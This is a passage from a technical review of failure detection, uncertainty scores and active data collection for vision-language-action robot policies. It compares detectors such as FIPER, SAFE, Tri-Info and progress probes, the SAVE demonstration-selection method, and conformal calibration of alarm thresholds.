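FIPER, by Römer, Kobras and colleagues, reduces false alarms by combining novelty with ACE, the entropy of sampled actions. It measures novelty by applying RND to the output of the policy's own frozen observation encoder. Differences that the encoder ignores therefore don't affect the novelty score, and the detector can learn from a small dataset. The researchers used 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. FIPER sums each score over a sliding window, so that isolated unusual moments matter less, and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds.

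The table gives averages over the five tasks described earlier for ACE.

| Detector | What it measures | Balanced accuracy | First alarm (share of maximum length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | Observations | 0.61 | 9% |
| logpZO | Observations | 0.69 | 35% |
| RND on the policy's encoder | Observations | 0.67 | 18% |
| ACE | Actions | 0.74 | 25% |
| FIPER | Observations and actions | 0.78 | 30% |

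PCA-kmeans raised early alarms because it flagged almost every rollout, including 76% of the successful ones. FIPER detected 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successful rollouts. When the researchers changed its rule so that either warning alone could raise an alarm, it detected every failure but flagged 95% of successful rollouts.

Adding novelty to ACE improved balanced accuracy by at most 1 point on each of the three simulated tasks, by 3 points on the rope task and by 16 points on the chair task. The chair task had only 20 test rollouts, so the evidence for the combination depends heavily on one small test.

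Because FIPER requires both warnings, it also misses any failure that only one score detects. If the sampled actions agree during a smooth but mistaken movement, like the early releases in the Cover Object task, ACE stays low and FIPER raises no alarm, however unusual the scene is. With a regression head, ACE is always zero, so FIPER would never raise an alarm.

### Why novelty is a poor guide for generalist policies

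Novelty can be a good warning for a policy that does one task in a fixed workspace, as in Lee and Har's test with the black cup. But developers expect a VLA to handle tasks and scenes it has not seen before. According to *SAFE*, leading VLAs succeed in about 30% to 60% of attempts at unseen tasks on real robots. If a detector flagged every such attempt, 30% to 60% of its alarms would be false and its balanced accuracy on those tasks would be 0.5.

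Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, measured this effect using π_0.5 on six tasks from VLABench, a simulated manipulation benchmark. They recorded 600 rollouts, half of them failures. They first trained the detectors on all six tasks. They then trained them on three tasks and tested them on the other three, averaging the results over all 20 possible splits.

| Score | AUROC, all tasks in training | AUROC, unseen tasks |
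|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| Density of image features | 0.881 | 0.667 |
| RND | 0.874 | 0.661 |
| ACE | 0.793 | 0.843 |

All three novelty scores lost more than 0.2 on unseen tasks, probably because every rollout of an unseen task looks unusual, which hides the smaller differences between successes and failures. ACE did not have this problem because it depends on the policy's actions and does not need a model of familiar observations.

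### SAFE

A detector trained on data that includes failures can avoid treating novelty as failure. *SAFE* trains a small classifier on the VLA's internal features. At each query, *SAFE* takes the policy's final-layer hidden state, just before the policy turns it into action tokens or a velocity, and combines its values into a single vector $e_t$.

The idea came from a two-dimensional map of these features for π_0-FAST. Features from failing rollouts clustered in the same region, even across different tasks. In one example, the features stayed outside that region until the robot dropped a pot. If this pattern holds generally, a detector trained on some tasks should also work on others.

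*SAFE* has two versions. SAFE-MLP uses a small feed-forward network $q$ to give each query a value between 0 and 1, and adds up the values:

$$p_t=\sigma(q(e_t)),\qquad s_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t}p_j$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Training uses a label $y$ for the whole rollout, with 1 for failure and 0 for success, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLP}}=y\sum_{t=1}^{T}(t-s_t)+(1-y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t$$

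For a failed rollout, this loss equals $\sum_j(T-j+1)(1-p_j)$, because $p_j$ is part of every score from query $j$ onward. The first query therefore counts $T$ times as much as the last. This weighting encourages early alarms, but it also trains the network to output high values early in the rollout, when the robot may not have made a mistake yet.

SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one query to the next. The network outputs a score between 0 and 1 at every query, and training uses cross-entropy to compare each score with the rollout's label.

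To test whether the detectors transfer, the researchers held out three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. In SimplerEnv, they held out one of four tasks for each of two robots. They repeated the tests with three random splits. The table gives the AUROC on unseen tasks, followed by the averages for seen and unseen tasks.

| Detector | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π_0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | π_0, LIBERO-10 | π_0, SimplerEnv | Average, seen | Average, unseen |
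|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| logpZO | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| RND | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Variance of ten sampled chunks | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

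The nearest-neighbour, logpZO and RND baselines also used failure data here. Each took the difference between a score computed from the successful rollouts and one computed from the failed rollouts. *SAFE*'s lead therefore comes from how it uses the failures. The lead is concentrated in SimplerEnv, where each robot had only one unseen task per split. On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, nearest neighbours did slightly better than both versions of *SAFE* for π_0-FAST, and the variance of sampled chunks did slightly better for π_0.

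The researchers then ran π_0-FAST on a real Franka arm in 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task, and held out three tasks. SAFE-MLP had the highest AUROC, while SAFE-LSTM performed about as well as the best baseline, a nearest-neighbour score. Both versions took less than a millisecond per query because the policy had already computed the features. In two example failures, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

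### Finding the steps that signal failure

A failed rollout can contain many correct actions before the mistake, but *SAFE* labels all of them as failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, developed a detector that works out from whole-rollout labels which steps matter. It uses a small recurrent network with two training losses. One compares the highest score in a failed rollout with the highest score in a successful one:

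$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inter}}=\max\left(0,\;m_r-\max_t s_t^{\text{fail}}+\max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\right)$$

The other finds the largest increase between consecutive scores in the failed rollout and treats it as the start of the failure. It then compares the average scores before and after that point:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{intra}}=\max\left(0,\;m_o-\bar s_{\text{after}}+\bar s_{\text{before}}\right)$$

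The margins $m_r$ and $m_o$ set how large the gaps should be. For π_0, they are 1 and 0.5. Suppose a failed rollout has scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, and the highest score in a successful one is 0.3. The first loss is $1-0.8+0.3=0.5$, so training still pushes the two peaks apart. The largest increase is at the third step, where the average rises from 0.15 over the earlier steps to 0.75 over the remaining ones. This gap of 0.6 exceeds $m_o$, so the second loss is zero.

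Park and colleagues tested the detector on LIBERO-10, VLABench and a real arm that handled cubes and kitchen objects. The table gives balanced accuracy on unseen tasks.

| Policy and tasks | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | logpZO | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.834 | 0.775 | 0.686 | 0.545 | 0.639 |
| π_0, LIBERO-10 | 0.892 | 0.801 | 0.609 | 0.681 | 0.623 |
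| π_0.5, VLABench | 0.713 | 0.641 | 0.484 | 0.674 | 0.704 |
| π_0.5, real cubes | 0.914 | 0.797 | 0.714 | 0.660 | 0.658 |
| π_0.5, real kitchen | 0.972 | 0.878 | 0.595 | 0.837 | 0.644 |

The detector did best in all five settings, although its lead over nearest neighbours on VLABench was less than 1 point. SAFE-LSTM was 8 to 28 points behind SAFE-MLP in this comparison, but *SAFE* found the two about equally good by AUROC. Some of the differences may therefore come from how the researchers implemented each baseline and set its threshold.

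A more controlled comparison kept the network and other settings the same but gave every step the rollout's label. Balanced accuracy fell by 19 points for both OpenVLA and π_0. Most of the benefit came from the loss that compares the peaks, which on its own reached 0.825 for OpenVLA and 0.856 for π_0. The two losses together reached 0.843 and 0.888.

### Naming the type of failure

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* that a detector trained on what happens after a mistake learns to recognise attempts that have already failed, not those about to fail. To train their detector, VLA-TuG, they marked the time of each failure, labelled the steps before it as failure and discarded those after it. VLA-TuG passes features from the policy's vision-language backbone through a recurrent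 network. One output estimates the risk of failure and another selects one of ten failure types, such as a failed grasp or a lack of progress.

Their main metric counts a failure as detected only if the alarm comes no later than the mistake. They average the share of failures detected over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%, so a perfect detector scores 100 and random alarms would score roughly 20 at most. When they held out a whole skill, such as stacking, VLA-TuG scored 39.0 and SAFE-LSTM 30.1. On new tasks that used familiar skills, the two were about equal, at 40.2 and 40.4. On unseen tasks with a real robot, VLA-TuG scored only 25.8 and SAFE-LSTM 25.1.

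Predicting the type of failure is useful because a robot could retry a missed grasp but should stop before pushing something off a table. For unseen simulated tasks, Podolinsky and colleagues report accuracy up to 79% higher than always guessing the most common type. Their metric averages accuracy over the types, so if all ten types occur, always guessing one type scores 10%, and a 79% improvement raises that to about 18%. With three guesses, the improvement was up to 44%, or from 30% to about 43% under the same assumption. These predictions can narrow down the possible causes but are usually too inaccurate to select a specific correction automatically.

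### Signals that transfer between policies

*SAFE* and its successors learn from one policy's internal features. Another policy may represent the same scene with different numbers, even if the two have the same architecture. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tri-Info*, therefore trained a detector on three statistics that describe how a robot's actions and observations relate to each other:

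- the entropy of its recent actions, which measures how varied they are;
- the mutual information between consecutive actions, which measures how well one action predicts the next;
- the mutual information between an action and the observations before and after it, which measures how closely the action is tied to changes in the scene.

A separate network first compresses the policy's features, and the detector then estimates each statistic from a sliding window of steps. For each statistic, a small recurrent network converts the history of values into a probability of failure, and the detector averages the three probabilities. The action entropy in *Tri-Info* measures variation over time, whereas ACE compares several possible actions at one moment. *Tri-Info* needs only the executed actions, so it also works with policies that return one action per observation.

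The statistics change differently for each type of failure. When a robot freezes, the entropy of its actions collapses. When it drifts away from its goal, entropy rises and consecutive actions become less related. In a phantom grasp, the robot moves as if it were holding an object that it failed to pick up, and its actions are no longer related to changes in the scene. Yang and colleagues found these patterns in 20 annotated rollouts of each type.

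When the training and test rollouts came from the same policy and environment, *Tri-Info* had an average balanced accuracy of 0.83 and *SAFE* 0.82. When the detectors were trained on π_0 rollouts and tested on π_0.5 rollouts in LIBERO, *Tri-Info* scored 0.90, while *SAFE*, FAIL-Detect and FIPER all scored 0.50. After training on π_0.5 rollouts in LIBERO, *Tri-Info* scored 0.70 on a real robot running the same policy, and *SAFE* scored 0.60.

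Transfer still requires rollouts from the new policy to train the compression network, but they don't need to be labeled as successes or failures. Using the executed actions and joint positions directly avoids this training, but it reduced average accuracy after transfer from 0.865 to 0.794.

### Measuring progress

Many failing robots stop making progress, and a detector can learn what progress looks like without seeing any failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the policy's internal activations, to predict what fraction of a task remains. In a successful rollout of length $T$, the correct answer at step $t$ is $1-t/T$, so the labels require no human work. During a new rollout, the failure score compares the probe's estimate $\hat\zeta_t$ with the fraction that would normally remain:

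$$s_t=\hat\zeta_t-\left(1-\frac{t}{\mu_T}\right)$$

where $\mu_T$ is the average length of a successful rollout. If successful attempts take 100 steps on average, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. A robot that has missed its grasp may still look as if it has 70% left, which gives a score of 0.3. The score also contains a clock, since it keeps rising if the probe's estimate stays the same.

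The probe had an AUROC of 0.909 on the six VLABench tasks and 0.900 on unseen tasks. SAFE-MLP, which also trained on 300 failures, had 0.930 and 0.896. A probe on the policy's activations predicted progress and separated failures from successes better than one on the activations of PaliGemma, the vision-language model that π_0.5 starts from. Training on robot actions therefore seems to add useful information about progress.

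The real-robot results are harder to interpret. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how well each score separated the moments after a failure from all other moments. They report an average AUROC across six tasks of 0.78 for the probe and 0.69 for logpZO. But the plain averages of the six task values are 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for logpZO, so the ranking depends on how the tasks are combined. On held-out tasks, the probe had a clearer lead, 0.81 to 0.69.

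The probe's AUROC was 0.26 on a task where the robot had to pour coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any. Beans can spill by chance even if the robot moves as it did in the demonstrations, and they occupy a small part of the image. AUROC values are also unstable with ten failures per task. The probe's AUROC on the same task was 0.84 when it was trained on other tasks.

### Predicting success as a value

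*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) treats failure detection as value estimation, a standard problem in reinforcement learning. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the value of a situation is the probability $p$ that the policy will succeed from there. For a prediction $V$ and an outcome $Y$ of 1 or 0, the expected Brier score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(V-Y)^2\right]=(V-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

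The best prediction is therefore $V=p$. The remaining term, $p(1-p)$, comes from chance, and no predictor with the same information can remove it.

Temporal-difference learning trains each prediction to match the next one, and only the last prediction to match the outcome. Suppose a robot makes a good grasp, which raises its estimated chance of success to 0.9, but then drops the object through bad luck. Training on outcomes would label the whole rollout as a failure. Temporal-difference learning instead trains the predictions before the grasp toward the estimate of 0.9.

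Token probabilities predicted failure poorly in earlier experiments, but after calibration with temporal-difference learning, a VLA's action probabilities became competitive with other predictors of success. They therefore contain some information about the outcome, though extracting it requires rollouts labelled as successes or failures.

### Chance of failure is not epistemic uncertainty

Novelty, epistemic uncertainty and the chance of failure often rise together, but each can be high without the others.

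| Situation | Novelty | Epistemic uncertainty about the action | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wallpaper is new, but the policy handles the task as usual | High | Low | Low |
| The robot makes a well-practised grasp on a slippery cup | Low | Low | High |
| Two plausible models choose different grasps, and both grasps work | Low or high | High | Low |
| The plate has moved, and the policy repeats a memorised movement | Low or high | High, although trained copies may agree | High |

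Supervised detectors estimate the last column, so they can detect confident errors, which scores based on disagreement tend to miss. OpenVLA often froze when it failed, and SAFE-MLP separated its failures from its successes better than the variance of sampled actions did. The cause of the risk matters little to someone who only wants to know when to stop the robot.

The cause of a failure matters more when deciding how to improve the policy. More demonstrations of the same grasp may not help with a slippery cup, but demonstrations with the plate in new positions could correct the memorised movement. A detector that gives both situations a 70% chance of failure does not distinguish between them. Predicting the type of failure helps only partly, since a failed grasp can result from missing data or from bad luck.

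A trained detector also has epistemic uncertainty, because it learned from a limited set of failures and can be wrong when a new failure looks different. On VLABench, the balanced accuracy of Hide-and-Seek fell from 0.856 on seen tasks to 0.713 on unseen ones. A low score in an unfamiliar scene can mean either that the policy is doing well or that the detector wasn't trained on this kind of failure.

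### What failure data costs and what it buys

The main argument for learning from successes alone is that failures are hard to record and too varied to cover. Xu and colleagues found six kinds of failure in one simulated task of placing a square on a peg, including slips at different times and several tilted placements. Römer, Kobras and colleagues add that causing failures on purpose can endanger the robot and its surroundings. *SAFE*'s real-robot test used 390 failures, which would take a small laboratory a lot of work to record.

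But developers who test a VLA on new tasks record many failures anyway, and labelling them can be cheap. Hide-and-Seek needs only the outcome of each rollout. Podolinsky and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to label the time and type of failure from video, at about one cent per failed rollout. Running the robot is the expensive part, and detectors that learn only from successes also need recorded rollouts.

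In the VLABench experiment, SAFE-MLP and the progress probe learned from the same 300 successful rollouts, but SAFE-MLP also learned from 300 failed ones, so comparing them gives a direct estimate of what failure data adds. On unseen tasks, the two separated failed rollouts from successful ones almost equally well. SAFE-MLP was better at identifying the moments after a failure had begun, with an AUROC of 0.866 against 0.794 for the probe. In this test, failure data mainly helped to locate the failure in time, although the result comes from one policy and six tasks.

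Failure data can also become outdated. *SAFE* performed no better than chance when Yang and colleagues trained it on π_0 and tested it on π_0.5, so developers who replace their policy may have to record new failures before they can rely on such a detector again.

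## Does high uncertainty show where more training data would help?

A score can predict failures without measuring epistemic uncertainty, so using the score to choose training data is a more direct test of whether it does. Epistemic uncertainty is by definition reducible with the right data, so if a score measures it well, demonstrations collected where the score is high should improve the policy faster than demonstrations chosen at random. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also recommends judging methods by their use in decisions such as data acquisition.

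The benefit depends on which data is added. Suppose a robot has to open a jar, and the lid either unscrews or lifts off. If every demonstration so far starts with the jar already open, adding more like them leaves the uncertainty about the lid at 1 bit, while a single demonstration with a closed jar removes it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses an example of this form to prove that the usual measure, mutual information, can stay constant however much data arrives from the original source. If one new demonstration in 100 shows a closed jar, random collection takes 100 demonstrations on average to find the first, whereas using a good score to choose what to collect could find it immediately.

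Theory does not guarantee that ensembles provide such a score. Young also proves that disagreement between ensemble members can fall to zero while the true uncertainty remains, or can depend mainly on the scale of the random starting weights. Experiments are needed to test whether this disagreement is useful for choosing robot data.

### Uncertainty and success on the same tasks

Römer and colleagues also ranked the ten LIBERO-Long tasks by uncertainty and success using two more policies and scores other than the SmolVLA backbone scores described earlier. They averaged each score over the first frames of a task's starting scenes and repeated the ranking over 15 rounds of fine-tuning, adding randomly chosen demonstrations in each round. In the table, 1 again means that success always falls as uncertainty rises.

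| Score | SmolVLA | X-VLA | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFD (velocity-field disagreement) | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| GU (entropy of chunks from the same noise) | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Distance between final actions | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| ACE (entropy of one policy's samples) | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.29 |

X-VLA has 900 million parameters. FastWAM has 6 billion and learns to predict future images as well as actions. The scores rank in the same order for all three policies. This order fits the theory, since the scores that best separate disagreement between models from random sampling do best.

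The exact values are less certain because they come from only ten tasks. For FastWAM, VFD's correlation had a standard deviation of 0.17 across three training seeds, which is as large as its lead over GU.

The experiment's design also helps explain the high values. The initial training data included three of the ten tasks, because without them the policy failed at all the others. A score that only separated those three from the other seven would reach 0.80 if the three also had the highest success rates. Separating the tasks this way supports interpreting VFD as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, since the researchers created the difference in data themselves, but it is little evidence of how well VFD ranks the remaining seven tasks.

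A second test changed only the instruction. Römer and colleagues wrote five versions of each LIBERO-Long prompt, from the original to a heavily altered one. In the most altered version, "put both moka pots on the stove" became "move the two moka pots onto the cooktop". Of the uncertainty scores they compared, VFD rose most consistently as success fell.

On SmolVLA, VFD between two separately trained copies also followed task success much more closely over the first five rounds than VFD with a second model drawn from a last-layer posterior. Fitting that posterior took about five hours per checkpoint, ten times as long as fine-tuning a second copy.

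### How SAVE chooses demonstrations

SAVE, the active fine-tuning method that Römer and colleagues built on VFD, works in rounds. At the start of a round, it computes VFD for every candidate starting scene and averages the values within each task $k$ to get a task score $U_k$. It then samples tasks with probabilities

$$w_k=\frac{U_k^{\,\beta}}{\sum_j U_j^{\,\beta}}$$

where the exponent $\beta$, which the method calls a temperature, sets how strongly the choice favours uncertain tasks. For each sampled task, an expert provides a demonstration from the most uncertain starting scene. SAVE then fine-tunes both ensemble members on a mixture of old and new demonstrations, in equal parts on LIBERO, and computes new scores for the next round.

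With three tasks whose scores are 1, 2 and 4, the probabilities would be:

| Temperature | Task with score 1 | Task with score 2 | Task with score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 14% | 29% | 57% |
| 2.5 | 3% | 15% | 83% |

Römer and colleagues argue that the simpler method of picking the most uncertain scenes overall does badly because a few unusual scenes could take up the whole budget and leave other tasks without data. Collecting in batches makes this worse because the scores do not change until the next round of training. The first demonstration of an unfamiliar task may remove much of the uncertainty, but the method would keep selecting that task for more demonstrations, even if they add little. Random sampling spreads the batch over several tasks without having to predict how each demonstration will change the scores.

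*Active Fine-Tuning of Multi-Task Policies* (2024) describes AMF, a method designed to predict where more training data would help. In the version that Römer and colleagues implemented, AMF uses gradients from the policy's last layer to estimate how much a demonstration of each task would reduce uncertainty across all tasks. It picks the task with the largest estimated reduction, then updates the estimates before picking again.

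### Gains in simulation

Each method collected five demonstrations per round, for a total of 75 on LIBERO-Long and 150 on Push-T. The table gives the average success rate over the last three rounds, in percent.

| Method | Push-T, small policy | LIBERO-Long, SmolVLA | LIBERO-Long, X-VLA | LIBERO-Long, FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 46.3 | 52.6 | 45.1 | 64.8 |
| Most visually diverse scenes | 51.2 | 53.1 | 49.0 | 63.9 |
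| AMF | n/a | 59.4 | 51.0 | 69.4 |
| SAVE with action distance | 45.0 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 71.6 |
| SAVE with GU | 54.3 | 61.0 | 49.2 | 70.6 |
| SAVE with VFD | 59.3 | 66.1 | 52.9 | 74.8 |

SAVE with VFD finished 8 to 14 points above random choice and 2 to 5 points above the best alternative. With SmolVLA, it needed half as many demonstrations as random choice to reach the same late success rates.

Most of the gain on LIBERO-Long came from choosing tasks. With SmolVLA, replacing VFD's choice of tasks with a uniform one lowered performance by 11.1 points, while replacing its choice of starting scenes lowered it by 3.4. Push-T has only one task, so the whole 13-point gain over random choice came from choosing starting scenes. SAVE takes the most uncertain scenes on Push-T, which suggests that this rule is harmful mainly when the budget has to be divided among several tasks.

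VFD's lead over GU is less certain on LIBERO-Long than on Push-T. Römer and colleagues tried several temperatures on LIBERO-Long and reported the one with the highest final success for each score. For SmolVLA after 15 rounds, VFD reached 59.2% at a temperature of 1 and 67.1% at 2.5, while GU did best at 1, with 64.0%. A user would have to collect a new set of demonstrations for every setting to tune the temperature this way. Success with both scores stayed well above success with random choice at all temperatures from 1 to 2.5, so the benefit of using uncertainty does not depend on the tuning. On Push-T, where the temperature plays no role, VFD beat GU in nine of ten paired runs, by 5 points on average.

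### Results on a real robot

For the real-robot test, the researchers started from SmolVLA policies trained on about 2,500 episodes from DROID, a large robot dataset. They then collected demonstrations for the bowl-placing, bowl-stacking and drawer tasks described earlier, ten per round. After 150 demonstrations, SAVE with VFD averaged a 47% success rate, including partial credit for completed stages, which was 8 to 25 percentage points above the other methods.

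Random choice came second, at 39%. SAVE with GU had beaten random choice in every simulated setting, but on the real robot it stopped improving on some tasks, as did choosing diverse scenes. Choosing data with a weaker uncertainty score can therefore be worse than choosing it at random. The margin of SAVE with VFD over random choice is imprecise, since an evaluation with 30 rollouts has a standard error of up to 9 points. However, SAVE with VFD also led at smaller budgets, and the other methods needed at least 30 more demonstrations to match it, if they matched it at all.

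### Choosing once from a fixed pool

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues tested a simpler procedure with CoMP, their method for carrying a last-layer posterior through generation. They scored the first frame of all 379 demonstrations in a LIBERO-10 pool, selected between 25 and 250 of them with SAVE's sampling rule, and fine-tuned SmolVLA once. They repeated this for five separately trained policies.

With the augmented head, CoMP-UKF improved success by 3.5 points over random choice, averaged over all budgets. The standard deviation across the five policies was 2.1 points, so the gain is small but probably real. CoMP-UKF also did better than VFD with two trained policies. CoMP-EKF did half a point worse than random choice.

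This gain is much smaller than SAVE's, partly because the average gives more than half of its weight to budgets of at least 150 demonstrations, about 40% of the pool. At those budgets, even random selections contain many of the same demonstrations. SAVE also computes new scores after each round, whereas this procedure doesn't update its scores to reflect gaps that its first choices have already filled.

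The augmented head seems to matter more than the choice of score. With the plain head, CoMP-UKF had no average gain, and the other scores also stayed close to random choice. With the augmented head, several of the other scores came within one standard deviation of CoMP-UKF. The augmented head adds image and instruction embeddings, and most of the ten tasks were missing from the original training data. Recognising unfamiliar instructions may therefore have been enough to find many useful demonstrations.

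BayesDiff's gain depended on the number of integration steps used for scoring. With the augmented head, the gain was 2.7 points at 10 steps, 0.5 at 25 and −2.9 at 50, while CoMP-UKF's gain stayed between 3.3 and 3.7. The sampling rule depends only on the ratios between scores, so the extra steps must have changed these ratios for BayesDiff, as they did on robomimic.

### Difficulties that appear after the first frame

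SAVE and the CoMP experiment both score only the first frame. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that a scene can look simple even if the contact between gripper and object is hard to control later. For example, two policies may agree on how to approach a Lego brick and differ only when it sticks to its plate, after the score has been computed.

In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) collected demonstrations that started partway through a task. They used the token-based policy π_0-FAST and a detector trained to predict from token probabilities when the robot needs help. During rollouts of five LIBERO-10 tasks with low success rates, they reset the simulator to the first state the detector flagged and recorded a demonstration from there to the end of the task. Training on these demonstrations raised average success over all ten tasks from 59.8% to 72.4%. Training on the same number of demonstrations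 of the same tasks, recorded from the usual starting positions, raised it only to 60.2%.

This is good evidence that the first frame is often the wrong place to start a demonstration, but weaker evidence for the uncertainty score, because Karli and Fitzgerald did not compare the flagged states with random states from the middle of a rollout. Demonstrations from any state the policy reaches by itself can teach it to recover from its own errors. A similar problem affects *VR-DAgger* (2026), which used Monte Carlo dropout to select parts of rollouts for human correction. Success rose by up to 23 points over ordinary imitation learning on three tasks with a dexterous robot hand, but some of that gain may come from correcting the policy's own mistakes, regardless of how the parts were chosen.

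Karli and Fitzgerald's results also show why SAVE mixes in old data. When they fine-tuned only on the new demonstrations, average success fell to 28.4%, and success on the five targeted tasks was 0.4%.

### Missing data or a hard task?

A correlation between uncertainty and success can't show whether a policy fails for lack of demonstrations or because the task requires great precision. Whether more demonstrations would help also depends on the robot's sensors. If the camera can't show which kind of lid a jar has, more demonstrations won't settle how to open it, but a second camera might. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) argues more generally that aleatoric uncertainty can become epistemic when the setting changes.

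SAVE's gains are better evidence than the correlations, because training on the selected demonstrations improved the policies. The most uncertain task's share of the total uncertainty also fell faster than under uniform sampling. This decline was not guaranteed, since *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) retrained classifiers on 1% to 100% of their data and found that estimates of epistemic uncertainty did not always fall as the data grew.

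Römer and colleagues did not compare SAVE with a method that gives more demonstrations to the tasks with the lowest measured success. If that method worked equally well, VFD's main benefit would be avoiding the test rollouts needed to measure success. In Karli and Fitzgerald's experiment, extra demonstrations of weak tasks from the usual starting positions helped very little, but their policy had already trained on those tasks.

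Another approach is to estimate the benefit of new data directly. *GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives every recorded demonstration a weight in training and calculates how a small change in that weight would affect the policy's error on a few demonstrations of the target task. It then averages this effect over each candidate task's demonstrations to choose which task to record next. On three LIBERO targets, the method matched or beat the best of four other selection methods, and its average result was better than that of eight roboticists who planned the collection themselves. The paper does not compare the method with uncertainty-based selection.

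Unlike SAVE, their method needs some demonstrations of the target task. But it can be used when new data has to come from somewhere else, such as a laboratory kitchen instead of a customer's home. High uncertainty about a jar in the customer's home would show that the policy lacks data, but not which laboratory jar would be the best substitute.

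## How is an alarm threshold set, and what does it guarantee?

Choosing demonstrations requires only a ranking of scenes by uncertainty, but a monitor that stops the robot also needs a threshold. The monitor interrupts successful rollouts if the threshold is too low and misses failures if it is too high. Most of the failure-detection studies described so far use conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from recorded successful rollouts to limit false alarms.

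### Calibrating on the highest score of each rollout

Split conformal calibration starts with $n$ successful rollouts that played no part in training the policy or the detector. A false alarm occurs if the score crosses the threshold at any point in a successful rollout, so only each rollout's highest score matters. Lee and Har sort these $n$ maxima and use the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, with

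$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up.

If a new successful rollout takes place under the same conditions, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions in the sorted list of old and new maxima. It exceeds the threshold only in the top $n+1-k$ positions, so the probability of a false alarm is $(n+1-k)/(n+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$. With 50 rollouts and a 5% target, $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ is 48.45, so $k$ is 49 and the new maximum causes a false alarm in two of the 51 positions.

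| Calibration rollouts | Target | $k$ | Threshold | False-alarm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 49 | 49th smallest maximum | 3.9% |
| 20 | 5% | 20 | Largest maximum | 4.8% |
| 19 | 5% | 19 | Largest maximum | 5.0% |
| 10 | 5% | 11 | No finite value | n/a |
| 10 | 10% | 10 | Largest maximum | 9.1% |
| 8 | 10% | 9 | No finite value | n/a |

This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new rollouts is equally likely. Independent rollouts under unchanged conditions satisfy it. The scores can have any distribution, and they don't need to be good at detecting failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses the same result to bound STAC's false alarms over a whole successful rollout.

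A threshold based on single steps does not provide this protection. If each of 50 steps had an independent 5% chance of an alarm, 92% of successful rollouts would contain at least one. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) set a threshold at the 95th percentile of single-step scores from a probe on OpenVLA's activations. They call this threshold "a calibration rule, not a safety guarantee". In failed rollouts with a partly covered image, their best probe distinguished steps shortly before the failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. But it also raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per rollout when the images were unaltered. Some of those warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 such rollouts.

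### Real robots with few calibration rollouts

A finite threshold requires $n \ge 1/\alpha-1$, which means at least 19 rollouts for a 5% target and 9 for a 10% target. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses exactly 19 successes per task at 5%, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. Lee and Har recorded 20 successes for their real robot, so their threshold there is also the largest maximum.

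Rao and colleagues set a 10% target, for which the formula gives $k=9$, but had only eight real successes. Using the largest of the eight maxima instead would raise the bound to 11%. FIPER, which combines novelty with the entropy of sampled actions, used ten successes per real task, so the strictest target each of its scores could meet was 9.1%.

Römer and colleagues tested velocity-field disagreement (VFD) with a threshold at the 90th percentile of the maxima, without the correction from $n$ to $n+1$. For ten rollouts, this threshold lies between the ninth and tenth smallest maxima, depending on how the software interpolates. The false-alarm probability can therefore be as high as 2/11, or 18%, even if conditions stay the same. For 20 rollouts, it can be up to 14%. This could explain part, but not all, of VFD's false-alarm rate of about a third on LIBERO-Plus. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) also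 uses an uncorrected percentile and describes its error level as approximate.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) splits the held-out successes in half 32 times and averages the resulting thresholds. This should make the threshold less dependent on any one calibration set, but the ranking argument doesn't apply to an average of thresholds.

Even a correctly calculated bound holds only on average over possible calibration sets. A laboratory has one set, and the threshold from that set may be too low by chance. If the threshold is the largest of 20 rollout maxima, there is a 12% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10%. If it is the 49th smallest of 50, the chance is about 3%. In a small set, one unusually jerky successful rollout can also raise the threshold so much that the monitor misses many failures.

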